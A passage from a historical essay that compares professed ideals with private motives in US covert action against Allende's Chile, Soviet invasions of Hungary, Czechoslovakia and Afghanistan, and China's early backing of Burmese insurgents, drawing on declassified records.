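Allende won 36 percent of the vote, some 39,000 votes ahead of the conservative Jorge Alessandri. Because no candidate had a majority, Congress would choose between the two men on October 24. On September 8 Kissinger chaired a meeting of the committee that approved covert operations, by then called the 40 Committee. According to the minutes of the 40 Committee (1970), two State Department officials warned that a coup could bring civil war and thought Allende "possibly the lesser of two evils." Kissinger asked the embassy for a "cold-blooded assessment" of a coup with American help.

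The frankest paper of that month, the National Security Council's *Chile — 40 Committee Meeting* (1970), concerned a plan to have Chile's Congress elect Alessandri, who would then resign so that Frei could run again in a new election. Viron Vaky, an aide, wrote it for Kissinger on September 14. He called American involvement "patently a violation of our own principles and policy tenets." He argued that if the principles meant anything, the United States should depart from them only to meet the gravest threats, and that it was hard to call Allende a mortal threat. He nevertheless treated the principles as one consideration among several, and recommended discreetly encouraging the plan because he thought it had some chance and the risks were acceptable.

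This plan became the center of Track I, the operations that the 40 Committee knew about. The committee set aside $250,000 to help Frei's associates, but nobody spent it. The only use anyone suggested was bribing members of Congress, which soon looked unworkable. The CIA counted 726 articles, broadcasts and other items that its propaganda had produced in Latin America and Europe in six weeks. All of these efforts depended on Frei, who refused to interfere with the constitutional process.

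Track II began on September 15, when Nixon told Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, to prevent Allende from taking office. Helms's notes of the meeting include "One-in-ten chance perhaps, but save Chile," "No involvement of Embassy" and "Make the economy scream." Nixon kept the operation from Korry and from the State and Defense Departments, and no member of the 40 Committee except Kissinger was supposed to know. Track I also came to include encouraging a coup, but only with Frei's consent, which Track II did not require.

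In October, CIA officers made 21 contacts with Chilean military and police officers and promised strong American support to those willing to stage a coup. The main obstacle was General René Schneider, the army's commander in chief, who opposed any coup. The CIA knew that every group of plotters planned to begin by abducting him, and it gave one group three submachine guns. On October 22 another group tried to kidnap Schneider and fatally shot him when he resisted. The CIA had been in touch with that group too, but had withdrawn its support for the group's specific plans a week earlier. Senate investigators heard conflicting testimony about how much the White House knew. Nothing they found shows that an American ordered the killing, but American officials were pressing for a coup that they knew would start with a kidnapping. In *Testimony of Edward M. Korry, Former U.S. Ambassador to Chile*,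 Korry said that he had requested the CIA's program in the country himself, and he called the murder "grotesque and inexcusable."

Two days after the shooting, Congress elected Allende by 153 votes to 35.

### "Correct but cool"

The State Department wanted to coexist with Allende and help the opposition beat him at the next election, in 1976. Hurwitch and Hartman (1970) told the secretary of state in *Briefing Memorandum* that mistreating an elected president could hurt the United States more in the hemisphere than his victory had. Kissinger thought coexistence so dangerous that he had the National Security Council meeting postponed by a day so he could brief Nixon alone. In the memorandum he prepared, which the National Security Archive has published, he warned that a "successful elected Marxist government" would set a precedent elsewhere, especially in Italy.

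At the meeting on November 6, Secretary of State William P. Rogers said that if the government had to be hostile, it should "do it right and bring him down." According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1970), Nixon's main worry was that Allende would consolidate his position and the world would see him succeed. Nixon wanted more money for Latin American armed forces, "power centers subject to our influence," and did not care what "the really democratic countries" in the region thought. He said the countries that mattered were Brazil and Argentina, which both had military governments.

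The National Security Council's *Policy Towards Chile* (1970), known as NSDM 93, set out the decision that followed. The United States would be "correct but cool" in public, so that Allende could not rally support against it, while it worked to "maximize pressures" on his government. It would stop new economic aid and use its influence in international banks to limit credit to Chile.

The United States was quite effective at cutting Chile's aid and credit. American bilateral aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971, and loans from the Inter-American Development Bank, where the United States had an effective veto on some lending, fell from $46 million in 1970 to $2 million in 1972. A dispute over property does not explain these cuts, though Washington had a real grievance. Chile nationalized its copper mines in July 1971, by a unanimous vote of Congress, and then deducted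 so much from the compensation for "excess profits" that it told American companies they owed it money. The US Export-Import Bank cited compensation when it held up a $21 million credit for airliners in August 1971, but it had first announced that decision in May, before the nationalization.

It is hard to say how much of the damage came from foreign causes and how much from domestic ones. Chile depended on a single export, had inherited one of the world's largest foreign debts per head, and suffered long strikes at home. It also found other lenders, and the International Monetary Fund provided about $90 million. The Senate staff declined to say whether foreign or domestic causes mattered more. While its other assistance shrank, the United States increased the number of Chilean military personnel it trained in Panama from 146 in 1971 to 257 in 1973.

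The 40 Committee authorized nearly $4 million for opposition parties, most of it for the Christian Democrats, and the CIA spent $1.5 million to support *El Mercurio*, the country's largest newspaper. During Track II, the CIA had also given $38,000 to Patria y Libertad, a far-right group that later became violent. The CIA hoped to create a pretext for the army to step in. Estimates of total spending from 1970 to 1973 range from $6.5 million to $8 million, depending on which projects they include.

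Officials publicly denied all this. In 1973 Charles Meyer, a former assistant secretary of state, told a Senate subcommittee that American policy had been "no intervention in the political affairs of Chile" and that the government had financed no parties or candidates. Meyer had attended the 40 Committee meeting of September 8, 1970. The charter of the Organization of American States, which the United States had signed, forbade intervention in another state's affairs "for any reason whatever."

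### The coup and the American part in it

On September 11, 1973, the Chilean armed forces overthrew the government. Allende died during the takeover, reportedly by suicide. The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States was directly involved in the coup.

The CIA had been close to the Chilean officers. In December 1971 it gave one of them a packet containing a forged letter, as part of a scheme to persuade the army that Chilean police investigators were working with Cuban intelligence against it. It also collected lists of people to arrest if there was a coup, though by its own account it never handed them over. When the CIA's Santiago station suggested in November 1971 that it should use its military contacts to bring about a coup, headquarters refused because the 40 Committee had not approved this. From July 1973 the agency received reports on the plans of the group that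 eventually carried out the coup. The Senate staff concluded that Washington had probably given Chilean officers the impression that it "would not look with disfavor on a military coup."

President Gerald Ford's administration withheld some White House papers from the investigators and refused to let officials testify in public. The papers from 1970 that have since come out prove that Nixon wanted Allende gone, but they do not show that Americans helped plan the coup of September 11, 1973. Kissinger later said that the United States had "created the conditions as best as possible." That is a serious responsibility, but a different one from staging a coup, which the CIA had tried to do in 1970.

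### Support for Pinochet

The junta under General Augusto Pinochet closed Congress, censored the press, outlawed the Marxist parties and suspended the others, including the Christian Democrats, whom the United States had financed for a decade.

At a staff meeting on October 1, 1973, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, heard reports of widespread executions. According to the transcript quoted by Unredacted (2015), he said that "however unpleasant they act, the Government is better for us than Allende was." American economic and military aid, including Export-Import Bank credits, rose from about $22 million in the fiscal year before the coup to $124 million in the next. CIA collaborators helped the junta draft its economic plan and a book justifying the coup. The agency told the new government that it would not support political repression at home and urged it to treat prisoners decently,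 but some CIA officers worried that help against foreign subversion could easily be used for domestic repression too.

Congress cut off military aid at the end of 1974. The next June, Pinochet declared that there would be no elections in his lifetime or his successor's. Kissinger therefore knew the nature of the regime when he met Pinochet in Santiago on June 8, 1976. The embassy had suggested telling Pinochet that his government was more repressive than circumstances required. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that Kissinger raised human rights and mentioned habeas corpus and constitutional guarantees. But he also told Pinochet, "We want to help, not undermine you." He presented human rights mainly as a difficulty with Congress, and advised Pinochet to release prisoners in larger groups for the "psychological impact."

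Pinochet complained twice about Orlando Letelier, an exiled former minister of Allende's who had influence in Washington. That September, an assassin's bomb killed Letelier in Washington. The Intercept's *How Henry Kissinger Paved the Way for Orlando Letelier’s Assassination* (2023) connects the murder to the meeting. The transcript suggests that Pinochet had little reason to fear Kissinger's displeasure, but it contains no hint that Kissinger expected an assassination.

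### Overthrowing a democracy to save it

American officials defended their actions in Chile by appealing to democratic ideals. On September 16, 1970, Kissinger told reporters that he had yet to meet anyone who firmly believed Chile would have another free election if Allende won. If that was right, blocking one lawful president might have protected every later election. After the secret operations became public in 1974, Ford said they were meant to preserve opposition newspapers and parties. Jack Devine, a former CIA officer, likewise argued in a 2014 memoir that the agency had been keeping Chile's institutions alive until the 1976 election. The historian Kristian Gustafson, in *Hostile Intent* (2007), holds Chileans, rather than the CIA, mainly responsible for the coup.

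This argument has some merit. Allende's government put *El Mercurio* under financial pressure, and in August 1973 the opposition majority in the Chamber of Deputies accused it of systematically violating the constitution. American intelligence analysts grew less worried about Chilean democracy between 1970 and 1972, but they did not know that the CIA was funding the opposition whose resilience they admired. The opposition might have fared worse without the money.

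Peter Kornbluh, the National Security Archive's specialist on Chile, replies that the State Department had proposed the policy Devine describes, and that Kissinger persuaded Nixon to reject it. NSDM 93 mentions neither democratic institutions nor the 1976 election. Kornbluh's reply is convincing as an account of what Nixon decided, but he goes a little too far in saying that the records completely disprove the defense, since some officials probably did fund the parties for the reason Ford gave.

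The dates also weigh against the defense. Track II began before Allende took office, so it cannot have been a response to anything he did as president. Once in office, he accepted defeats in Congress, and his coalition contested the March 1973 elections, winning 43 percent of the vote. Anyone who would suspend a democracy to save it also needs a reason to think that the replacement will give power back. Nixon's government had no such reason in 1970, when it offered support to any officers willing to attempt a coup.

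Kissinger's private argument is even harder to reconcile with the defense. He worried about the precedent of an elected Marxist government that succeeded, whereas a Chile that had abolished elections would have had little appeal to Italian voters.

### Applying the four tests

The United States acted against Allende mainly to protect its influence in Latin America. Dictatorship had little to do with the choice of target. At the November 6 meeting, Nixon distinguished Chile from Tito's Yugoslavia and Ceaușescu's Romania, communist states that held no free elections, because in Europe "we have to get along and no change is possible." Chile also posed little military threat. An interagency group that included the CIA and the Defense Department had concluded that the United States had no vital interests there and that Allende would not significantly alter the balance of power, though it expected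 a psychological setback and an advance for Marxism. Companies had interests in the copper mines and the telephone system, but they did not direct policy. The CIA turned down $1 million that the telephone company ITT offered for Alessandri's campaign, though it advised ITT on how to pay him directly, and ITT rejected a CIA proposal for disrupting the economy.

The United States did not choose Pinochet as it had chosen Zahedi and Castillo Armas, so his rise is weak evidence of what it wanted. Its conduct after he took power is stronger evidence, because it increased aid while elections remained canceled. In 1988, under a later administration, it backed a return to democracy in the plebiscite that Pinochet lost. He remained in power until 1990.

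Unlike the private papers on Iran, those on Chile show several officials in 1970 stating the professed ideals plainly and using them to argue against the policy. William D. Rogers, Kissinger's assistant secretary for Latin America, did the same after the coup. When Kissinger asked whether human rights were worse off than under Allende, Rogers answered that Allende had not closed the opposition party or all the newspapers, according to a record published by the National Security Archive.

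Such objections could limit the methods the United States used. In August 1973 the 40 Committee approved $1 million for opposition parties and private groups, on condition that the State Department and the new ambassador, Nathaniel Davis, agreed. Both opposed paying the private groups, some of which were known to want a coup, and none of the money had reached those groups when the army seized power three weeks later. But the United States put its interests first in deciding whether to accept an elected government. Under the same constitution, it had refused a coup in 1964, when Allende lost the election, and sought one in 1970, when he won.

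## Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan: Soviet force against socialist governments

Communists led all three governments that the Soviet Union attacked between 1956 and 1979, so Soviet leaders found it harder to describe them as ideological opponents than Nixon and Kissinger did with Allende. In Hungary, Soviet forces overthrew Imre Nagy, who had been a communist for more than thirty years. In Czechoslovakia, Moscow sent tanks against a ruling Communist Party that had promised to stay in the Soviet alliance. In Afghanistan, Soviet commandos killed Hafizullah Amin, a Marxist who had repeatedly asked Moscow for troops.

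A simple wish to spread socialism cannot explain these attacks, so they help to separate ideology from the desire for control as Soviet motives. They do so only partly, because Soviet leaders had a particular idea of what socialism was.

### Budapest, October 1956

Under Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's communists had copied Stalin's methods, including forced collective farming and show trials. On October 23, 1956, a student march in Budapest grew into a huge demonstration. The political police fired on a crowd outside the radio building, and young workers armed themselves with weapons from factory stores. That night the Hungarian party made Imre Nagy, a popular reformer, prime minister, and Soviet troops entered the city.

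Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet leader who knew Hungary best, had opposed sending troops. *Sixty Years On*, by the Hungarian historian Csaba Békés, quotes him as saying, "Let the Hungarians restore order for themselves." Moscow sent them before it received a written request. The Hungarian government's request is dated October 24, but Yuri Andropov, the Soviet ambassador, forwarded it only on October 28, in the cable known as *Andropov Report, 28 October 1956*. By then Nagy had replaced the man who signed it. Andropov later ran the KGB, the Soviet security service, and played a large part in the decisions to send troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979.

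The best evidence of what Soviet leaders said in private is *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Vladimir Malin, a party official, took the notes at meetings of the Presidium, the committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party and therefore the country. They are fragmentary, but he did not write them for the public. On October 28 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told the Presidium that Hungary's workers supported the uprising. He asked whether Hungary would have a government "with us" or one that would ask Soviet troops to leave. Mikhail Suslov, back from Budapest, was prepared to accept a few democrats in the cabinet but added, "There's no need to hold elections."

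### A promise of equality and a decision to invade

On October 30 the Presidium unanimously chose to negotiate and withdraw troops, which Khrushchev called the peaceful path. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's notes for that day, Foreign Minister Dmitri Shepilov said, "We support the principles of non-interference." Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, was ready to withdraw from all of Hungary if necessary.

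In the declaration they approved that day, the Soviet government promised equality and non-interference, and stated that a Warsaw Pact member could station forces in another member's territory only with that state's consent and at its request (CVCE, *Declaration by the Soviet Government*, 1956). It said it had ordered its troops to leave Budapest as soon as the Hungarian government thought this necessary. But it also claimed that "black reaction and counterrevolution" had joined the workers' legitimate protests, which gave it a possible excuse for using force later.

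Soviet newspapers printed the declaration on October 31, and on the same day the Presidium decided to invade. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's notes for October 31, Khrushchev argued that leaving Hungary would give "a great boost to the Americans, English, and French," who would take it as weakness. Britain and France had just begun bombing Egypt, a Soviet partner, and he feared that the West would add Hungary to its gains. He also said that the Soviet party would not accept a withdrawal. Only Maksim Saburov objected at first, saying that an invasion would vindicate NATO. Pyotr Pospelov suggested publicly justifying the invasion with the argument that "we will not let socialism in Hungary be strangled," which he may well have believed.

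At the same meeting, the leaders planned a new Hungarian government under János Kádár and Ferenc Münnich and an appeal from Münnich for Soviet help. Both men were still in Budapest, and a Soviet plane did not bring them to Moscow until the next evening.

Historians disagree about how much the Presidium was willing to give up on October 30. Békés reports that some scholars, above all Mark Kramer, who translated Malin's notes, believe the Soviet Union was briefly ready to let Hungary go. Békés argues that the Presidium would have withdrawn its troops only if Nagy kept the communist system and stayed in the Soviet bloc. He points out that Shepilov supported withdrawal but expected a long struggle with "national-Communism," so he evidently expected Hungary to remain communist. Békés also quotes Mikoyan as saying, "We simply cannot allow Hungary to be removed from our camp." This is weaker evidence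 because Mikoyan said it on November 1, after the decision to invade, though he was still arguing against the invasion.

Békés is probably right about what the Presidium hoped for, but the notes contain no agreed list of conditions. Either way, the Presidium abandoned the promise once it thought that keeping it would mean losing Hungary.

### Nagy leaves the Warsaw Pact

Nagy's government withdrew Hungary from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, on November 1, a day after the Presidium had decided to invade. Soviet apologists later treated the withdrawal as a reason for the invasion. Andropov (1956), in *Andropov Report, 1 November 1956*, described the cabinet meeting he attended that evening. Nagy demanded to know why new Soviet troops were crossing the border. When he got no satisfactory answer, the cabinet confirmed that Hungary would leave the pact, declare itself neutral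 and appeal to the United Nations. Nagy offered to drop the appeal, but not the neutrality, if the troops turned back. An hour later the Hungarian foreign ministry sent a note giving the Soviet advance as the reason for leaving the pact.

The sequence does not entirely rule out the pact as a motive. Nagy had raised the subject with Soviet envoys and mentioned it in a speech on October 31, and Kramer thinks this may have helped change Khrushchev's mind. The November 1 notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive also include Suslov's view that "only by means of an occupation can we have a government that supports us."

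Kádár argued against force. On November 2 he told the Presidium that "no one wanted counterrevolution" at a meeting he had attended, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, though he thought the situation was moving to the right by the hour. He warned that a Soviet attack would reduce the morale of Hungarian communists "to zero." He had voted for neutrality the day before, and he apparently did not yet know that the Presidium had chosen him to replace Nagy.

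Soviet officers kept negotiating a withdrawal while their forces gathered, and on November 3 they arrested the Hungarian negotiators. Soviet forces attacked before dawn the next day. Hungarian Review's *Revising Recent History and Constructing Counter-Revolution* (2017) recounts that Kádár announced his government in a recorded broadcast while Soviet aircraft took him to Szolnok, the Soviet command center. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the revolution and some 200,000 fled. Kádár's government hanged Nagy in 1958.

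### A workers' government bans the workers' councils

Worker control of factories was an old socialist ideal, and in October 1956 Hungarians began to practice it. On October 27 the national trade union leadership recommended that workers elect councils to run their own plants. The councils were to set wages, hire and fire managers and decide what to do with profits, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Workers' Council Movement* (1956). *Hungarian Revolution and Workers Councils* describes how councils everywhere threw out the director, party secretary and union official who had run each factory.

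Some of the Hungarians who rebelled in 1956 wanted a better socialism, but others did not. Mark Pittaway found in *The Revolution and Industrial Workers* (2007) that skilled workers in Budapest often did. At the United Lighting and Electrics factory, the party committee set up a council to get "trustworthy people" elected, but lost control of it. The council dismissed the managing director, gave low-paid workers a 15 percent raise and abolished the personnel department, through which the party and the secret police had watched the staff. But communists were banned from organizing at a nearby pharmaceuticals plant, and many workers who lived in villages wanted to break up the collective farms. Nagy had restored a multiparty system on October 30, and the communists had won only 17 percent of the vote in Hungary's free election of 1945, so Soviet leaders had some reason to fear that free elections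 would end communist rule.

Soviet leaders had less reason to fear the workers' councils as employers, but the councils did not survive either. After the invasion the councils led strikes for the revolution's demands, and the miners of Tatabánya stayed out for two months. On December 9 Kádár's Revolutionary Workers' and Peasants' Government banned the Central Workers' Council of Budapest. *Hungary 1956* (1996), a Trotskyist pamphlet by Union Communiste Internationaliste that is critical of Moscow, quotes Kádár accusing the council's members of "building a new power opposed to the executive institutions of the state." The description was fair, since the council was a rival power made up of workers.

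Kádár then gave workers much of what they wanted in wages and housing, and Pittaway finds that by 1958 his government was fairly popular in many factories. Moscow came to tolerate a more relaxed economy and culture in Hungary than in most of the bloc, but never a second center of political authority.

### Czechoslovakia's Action Program

The Czechoslovak reformers of 1968 knew what had happened to Nagy, and they avoided his most dangerous steps. Alexander Dubček became party leader in January, and on April 5 the party adopted its Action Program, which promised freedom of speech, assembly and travel, more independence for state companies, and equal status for Slovakia in a new federation. The party would keep its leading role but earn its authority by persuasion instead of giving orders to every institution in the country. The program made no room for opposition parties and reaffirmed the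 alliance with the Soviet Union. *Crisis in Czechoslovakia Texts*, in the collection Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, includes another Czechoslovak pledge of loyalty to the alliance, from July.

The press alarmed Soviet leaders most. Censorship had largely stopped by the spring, and in June parliament abolished it. Newspapers began to discuss the purges of the 1950s, in which Soviet advisers had taken part. In July the leaders of the Soviet Union and four of its allies wrote from Warsaw that the Czechoslovak party was losing control and that this concerned all of them.

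Soviet leaders then tried for weeks to get Dubček to restore control himself. They left talks in Čierna nad Tisou, on the Slovak-Soviet border, believing that he had promised to rein in the media and remove several liberal officials. On August 13 Leonid Brezhnev, who had succeeded Khrushchev, telephoned him, asked repeatedly why he had not done so and accused him of deceit. Dubček answered that such decisions had to go through the proper party bodies. Kieran Williams (1998), in *Nové zdroje o sovietskom rozhodovacom procese v priebehu československej krízy 1968*, argues from archival material that a fairly united Politburo, as the Presidium was by then called again, ordered the invasion because it believed Dubček was deceiving it. Western analysts had previously attributed the invasion to factional conflict in the Kremlin.

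That finding shows that the dispute was about obedience as well as doctrine. The complaints on the telephone were about who ran Czechoslovak television and whether Dubček had kept his word to Moscow. The Soviet Union also had a military reason to invade, because it had no divisions stationed in Czechoslovakia, which bordered West Germany.

### The letter, the invasion and the Moscow Protocol

Five hardliners in the Czechoslovak leadership invited Brezhnev to intervene. In a letter written in Russian, they warned that socialism in their country was in danger, asked for help by every available means, and asked him to keep the letter secret. One of them, Vasil Biľak, had it passed to the Soviet delegation in a men's lavatory at a conference in Bratislava on August 3. The letter stayed in a sealed file in Moscow until President Boris Yeltsin gave it to the Czechoslovak government in 1992. The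 five spoke for a minority of the party's leadership and had no authority to invite an intervention.

On the night of August 20, Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian forces entered Czechoslovakia. The hardliners had hoped to win a vote in the party's Presidium and welcome the troops, but the Presidium condemned the invasion by seven votes to four. The Soviet news agency announced that party and government leaders had asked for help, but could not name them. President Ludvík Svoboda refused to appoint a replacement government, and Soviet soldiers flew Dubček and several colleagues out of the country as prisoners.

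Moscow had now occupied Czechoslovakia but had no client government to run it, so it negotiated with the Czechoslovak leaders it had arrested. On August 26 all but one of the Czechoslovak leaders in Moscow signed the Moscow Protocol, a secret agreement described in janpalach.cz's *End of Hope*. They agreed to restore control of the press, protect officials who had sided with the Soviet Union, and annul a party congress that had met in a Prague factory to protest the invasion. The public version, carried in NZPA-Reuter's *Communique Text*, described "a free comradely discussion" and the "temporary entry" of troops. In October a treaty let Soviet forces stay "temporarily," supposedly as protection against West Germany, and the last of them left in 1991.

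Dubček lost his post in April 1969. His successor, Gustáv Husák, restored censorship and expelled about a fifth of the party's members. The new federation of Czech and Slovak republics was almost the only large reform to survive, and it posed no threat to party control.

### The Brezhnev Doctrine

Soviet leaders still had to reconcile the invasion with their promises of sovereignty. Sergei Kovalev attempted this in an article in the party newspaper *Pravda* in late September 1968. He argued that each Communist Party was responsible to the other socialist countries as well as to its own people, and that nobody should interpret sovereignty apart from the class struggle. In his view, a socialist country could choose its own methods only if they did not damage socialism at home or in the rest of the bloc. In November Brezhnev told a congress of the Polish party that a threat to socialism in one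 country was a common problem for all socialist countries.

Western writers called this the Brezhnev Doctrine. The Soviet government never accepted the name, and the idea predated Brezhnev's leadership. The Presidium acted on it in Hungary in 1956, one day after approving a declaration that emphasized the opposite.

The doctrine did tell allied governments roughly where the limits were. But it left the Soviet leadership as the only judge of when socialism was in danger, and therefore of when a socialist state was sovereign. The Czechoslovak party's own Presidium had found no threat that justified invasion, and Moscow overruled it.

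### Afghanistan: from refusal to invasion

In April 1978 the People's Democratic Party of Afghanistan, a small, badly divided Marxist party, seized power in Kabul. It decreed land reform and mass literacy classes in a largely rural and devout country, and imprisoned or shot people who objected. In March 1979 the city of Herat rebelled against the new government. Nur Muhammad Taraki, the country's leader, telephoned the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and begged for help. He suggested sending soldiers from Soviet Central Asia in Afghan uniforms so nobody would recognize them. Kosygin asked how many workers Herat had, and Taraki told him one or two thousand.

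The Politburo's minutes for that week show its members turning against intervention, the reverse of what happened in 1956. On March 17 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said that the Soviet Union must not lose Afghanistan under any circumstances, and his colleagues discussed sending troops. The next day they decided against it. Andropov, now head of the KGB, said that the country was too poor, religious and illiterate for socialism, and that the Soviet Union could save the revolution there only "with the aid of our bayonets," which he thought unacceptable. Gromyko added that Soviet soldiers would have to shoot at the Afghan people. He also worried about arms control talks with the United States, and said that the UN Charter gave no legal basis for intervening because no outside force had attacked Afghanistan.

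Some of these practical objections were also Marxist. Andropov cited Lenin's teaching on what a revolutionary situation required and concluded that Afghanistan was not in one.

That autumn Amin, Taraki's deputy, overthrew him and had him smothered. Brezhnev had embraced Taraki in Moscow a few weeks earlier and took the murder personally. Early in December Andropov wrote to Brezhnev that Amin was in secret contact with Americans and might turn to the West. Amin had studied in New York and had met the American chargé d'affaires in Kabul, who reported that Amin wanted better relations. No evidence has emerged that he was an American agent. Steve Coll writes in *Ghost Wars* (2004) that the KGB had earlier spread false stories that Amin worked for the CIA, and that these stories later circulated back to the KGB and worried it. Soviet officers also feared that the United States, which had already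 begun sending modest aid to the Afghan resistance, would replace its lost listening posts in Iran with new ones in Afghanistan.

On December 12 a few Politburo members approved a handwritten resolution titled "On the situation in 'A.'" It endorsed the "measures" proposed by Andropov, Gromyko and the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, but did not mention troops or spell out the country's name. The order was nearly as discreet as one for a covert operation, although it led to an invasion by a regular army that could not be hidden.

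The army crossed the border on December 25. Two days later a KGB agent poisoned Amin's food, and Soviet doctors who knew nothing of the plan revived him. That evening KGB special units stormed his palace and killed him, with the help of a Soviet battalion that he believed was there to protect him.

Moscow said publicly that the Afghan government had invited its forces under a 1978 friendship treaty. The government had asked for Soviet troops many times, but those troops had just killed its leader. Babrak Karmal, a rival communist whom the KGB had brought back from exile in Czechoslovakia, announced the change of government in a prerecorded broadcast, as Kádár had done in 1956.

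### Why Moscow installed a milder socialist

The Soviet Union's choice of Karmal is hard to reconcile with an aim of advancing socialism. He released thousands of political prisoners, promised to respect Islam and eased the land reform. His government replaced the red flag with one that included Islamic green. Soviet advisers encouraged this moderation because Amin's zeal had turned much of the country against the party. Despite these milder policies, Soviet forces stayed until February 1989 and lost about 15,000 soldiers, and the war killed at least several hundred thousand Afghans.

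A defender of the ideological explanation could say that Karmal's concessions were tactical, like Lenin's decision to allow private trade in 1921 to save Soviet power. The Politburo's internal report of December 31 said that Amin had endangered both the gains of the revolution and the security of the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders may have seen no difference between the two. But they had watched Amin's party kill and imprison its opponents for more than a year without trying to remove him for it, and they planned his removal once they doubted his loyalty.

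### Party control as the Soviet ideal

The best evidence that Moscow did export its system comes from Eastern Europe after 1945. The Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas recalled Stalin telling him that whoever occupied a territory would impose his own social system on it. Within a few years, communist parties backed by Soviet power took over Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. In Hungary, the Smallholders' Party had won the 1945 election with 57 percent of the vote, but Soviet authorities arrested its general secretary, Béla Kovács, in 1947 and held him for years. The new communist governments nationalized industry, set up planned economies and copied Soviet political institutions down to the titles. They also promoted collective farms, which Moscow would hardly have needed if it had wanted only friendly neighbors.

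Soviet leaders could also say that the interventions of 1956 and 1968 were consistent with their ideals. In Lenin's theory, workers could not reach socialism without a disciplined party to lead them. The Soviet constitution of 1977 called the Communist Party the leading and guiding force of society. For someone who believed this, a workers' council that defied the party threatened socialism even if every worker had voted for it, and a free press gave socialism's enemies an opening. On this view, keeping the party in power served both the ideal and the Soviet state's interest. The Presidium's private talk of "bourgeois restoration" supports this reading, because its members did not need to persuade one another that such a restoration would be bad.

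Several countries that Moscow left alone provide a test of the argument. Malin recorded that on October 21, 1956, with Poland in turmoil, Khrushchev recommended patience and everyone agreed. Władysław Gomułka, the new Polish leader, had assured Moscow that his reforms would threaten neither communist rule nor the bloc. Romania refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia and denounced it, but its party kept tight control at home, and Soviet troops stayed out. Békés sums up the later pattern as a choice Moscow offered its allies between some independence at home and some independence abroad.

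Finland is harder to explain by ideology. It had fought the Soviet Union twice and shared a long border with it, yet it kept competitive elections and private business after signing a treaty with Moscow in 1948. In 1955 Soviet troops left eastern Austria in return for a promise of neutrality. Moscow could evidently tolerate capitalist neighbors if it felt secure about their foreign policy.

Czechoslovakia is the best evidence that party control mattered to Moscow in its own right, because Dubček offered loyalty in foreign policy and Moscow invaded anyway. But Soviet leaders defended Communist rule only by parties they could rely on, which is difficult to tell apart from rule by Moscow. In 1968 they overruled the Czechoslovak party's leadership and annulled its congress, and in 1979 they had Afghanistan's Communist leader killed in his palace.

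### What the four tests show

Moscow used force against all three governments because it feared losing its hold on them. Others, such as Yugoslavia, had departed further from Soviet socialism without being invaded. Since its break with Moscow, Yugoslavia had private farms and its own system of workers' councils. On November 4, 1956, during the attack on Budapest, Vyacheslav Molotov told the Presidium to influence Kádár so that Hungary would not follow Yugoslavia's path, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Communists ruled Yugoslavia, so Molotov was objecting to an independent kind of socialism rather than to capitalism. Yugoslavia also had a large army and would have fought, so the lack of an invasion does not show that Moscow accepted its independence.

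The successors differed on economics and repression, but all owed their positions to Soviet force. Kádár had supported neutrality days before he took office, Husák had been one of Dubček's reformers, and Karmal was less radical than Amin. Soviet leaders cared more about whether they could depend on these men than about what the men had believed.

In private, Soviet leaders used the language of socialism much more than American officials used the language of democracy in the planning papers for Iran. They also used it to argue against intervention, as Shepilov did in 1956 and Andropov in March 1979. Their public statements were much less honest, especially their claims to have been invited. In Hungary they planned the appeal for help before they had someone to make it, and in Czechoslovakia they could not reveal who had signed the appeal.

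When the promise of equality conflicted with control, Soviet leaders chose control every time. Whether socialism also conflicted with control is less clear, because Soviet leaders had defined socialism in a way that almost ruled this out, though for ordinary Hungarians the two could certainly conflict. On November 2, 1956, Münnich told the Presidium that ordinary Hungarians were certain their regime survived only through Soviet support. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev declined to use force to keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in power, and by the end of that year most of them had fallen.

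## China: professed non-interference and support for revolutions abroad

China has made non-interference more central to its diplomacy than the United States or the Soviet Union did. Yet under Mao Zedong it armed and trained rebels in neighboring countries, and in Burma its officers helped command them.

In *On China* (2011), Henry Kissinger called American exceptionalism missionary and wrote that China "does not proselytize." The blogger Arjun Panickssery quotes this passage in *China Derangement Syndrome* to argue that Americans have little reason to fear a Chinese lead in AI. Panickssery also writes that China has "almost no history of covertly backing palace coups abroad" and that it has never tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert means. China's record is very different for coups, insurgencies and border wars. A coup replaces a government from inside the capital, usually in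 days. An insurgency is a long armed campaign, usually from the countryside. A border war may leave both governments in place.

### The Five Principles and the duty to help revolutions

The Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence first appeared in a treaty between China and India on trade and pilgrimage between India and Tibet. The treaty, published by the Wilson Center as *Agreement between the Republic of India and the People's Republic of China* (1954), lists them as mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *China's Initiation of the Five Principles of Peaceful Co-Existence* that Premier Zhou Enlai had proposed them to Indian negotiators on December 31, 1953. In June 1954 he and the prime minister of Burma also endorsed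 them. On November 1, 1956, China declared that they should apply all the more between socialist countries. Three days later Soviet troops attacked Budapest, and China supported the attack.

Chinese leaders also professed a duty to help revolutions. In February 1965 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, told Mao that each communist party should decide for itself whether to start a guerrilla war. Mao answered, "We must stimulate." Zhou reconciled this duty with non-interference by saying that the Chinese state kept good relations with other states while the Chinese party helped other parties, a distinction that was mostly nominal because the party controlled the state.

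### Burma

In the early 1950s, 143 Burmese communists trekked to China to ask for help with their rebellion. The journalist Bertil Lintner, in *The People's Republic of China and Burma* (2017), recounts that the Chinese housed them in Sichuan and sent them to party schools, but gave them no arms while Burma's elected government was in office. In 1960 the two countries signed a treaty of friendship and non-aggression and settled their border.

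General Ne Win seized power in Burma in March 1962. That August the exiles were allowed to publish attacks on him in China, and late in 1963 some of them began surveying routes into Burma. The Chinese also brought in Naw Seng, a hero of the Second World War who had rebelled, fled to China and settled on a commune. His men started military training in 1965 and crossed into Burma on January 1, 1968.

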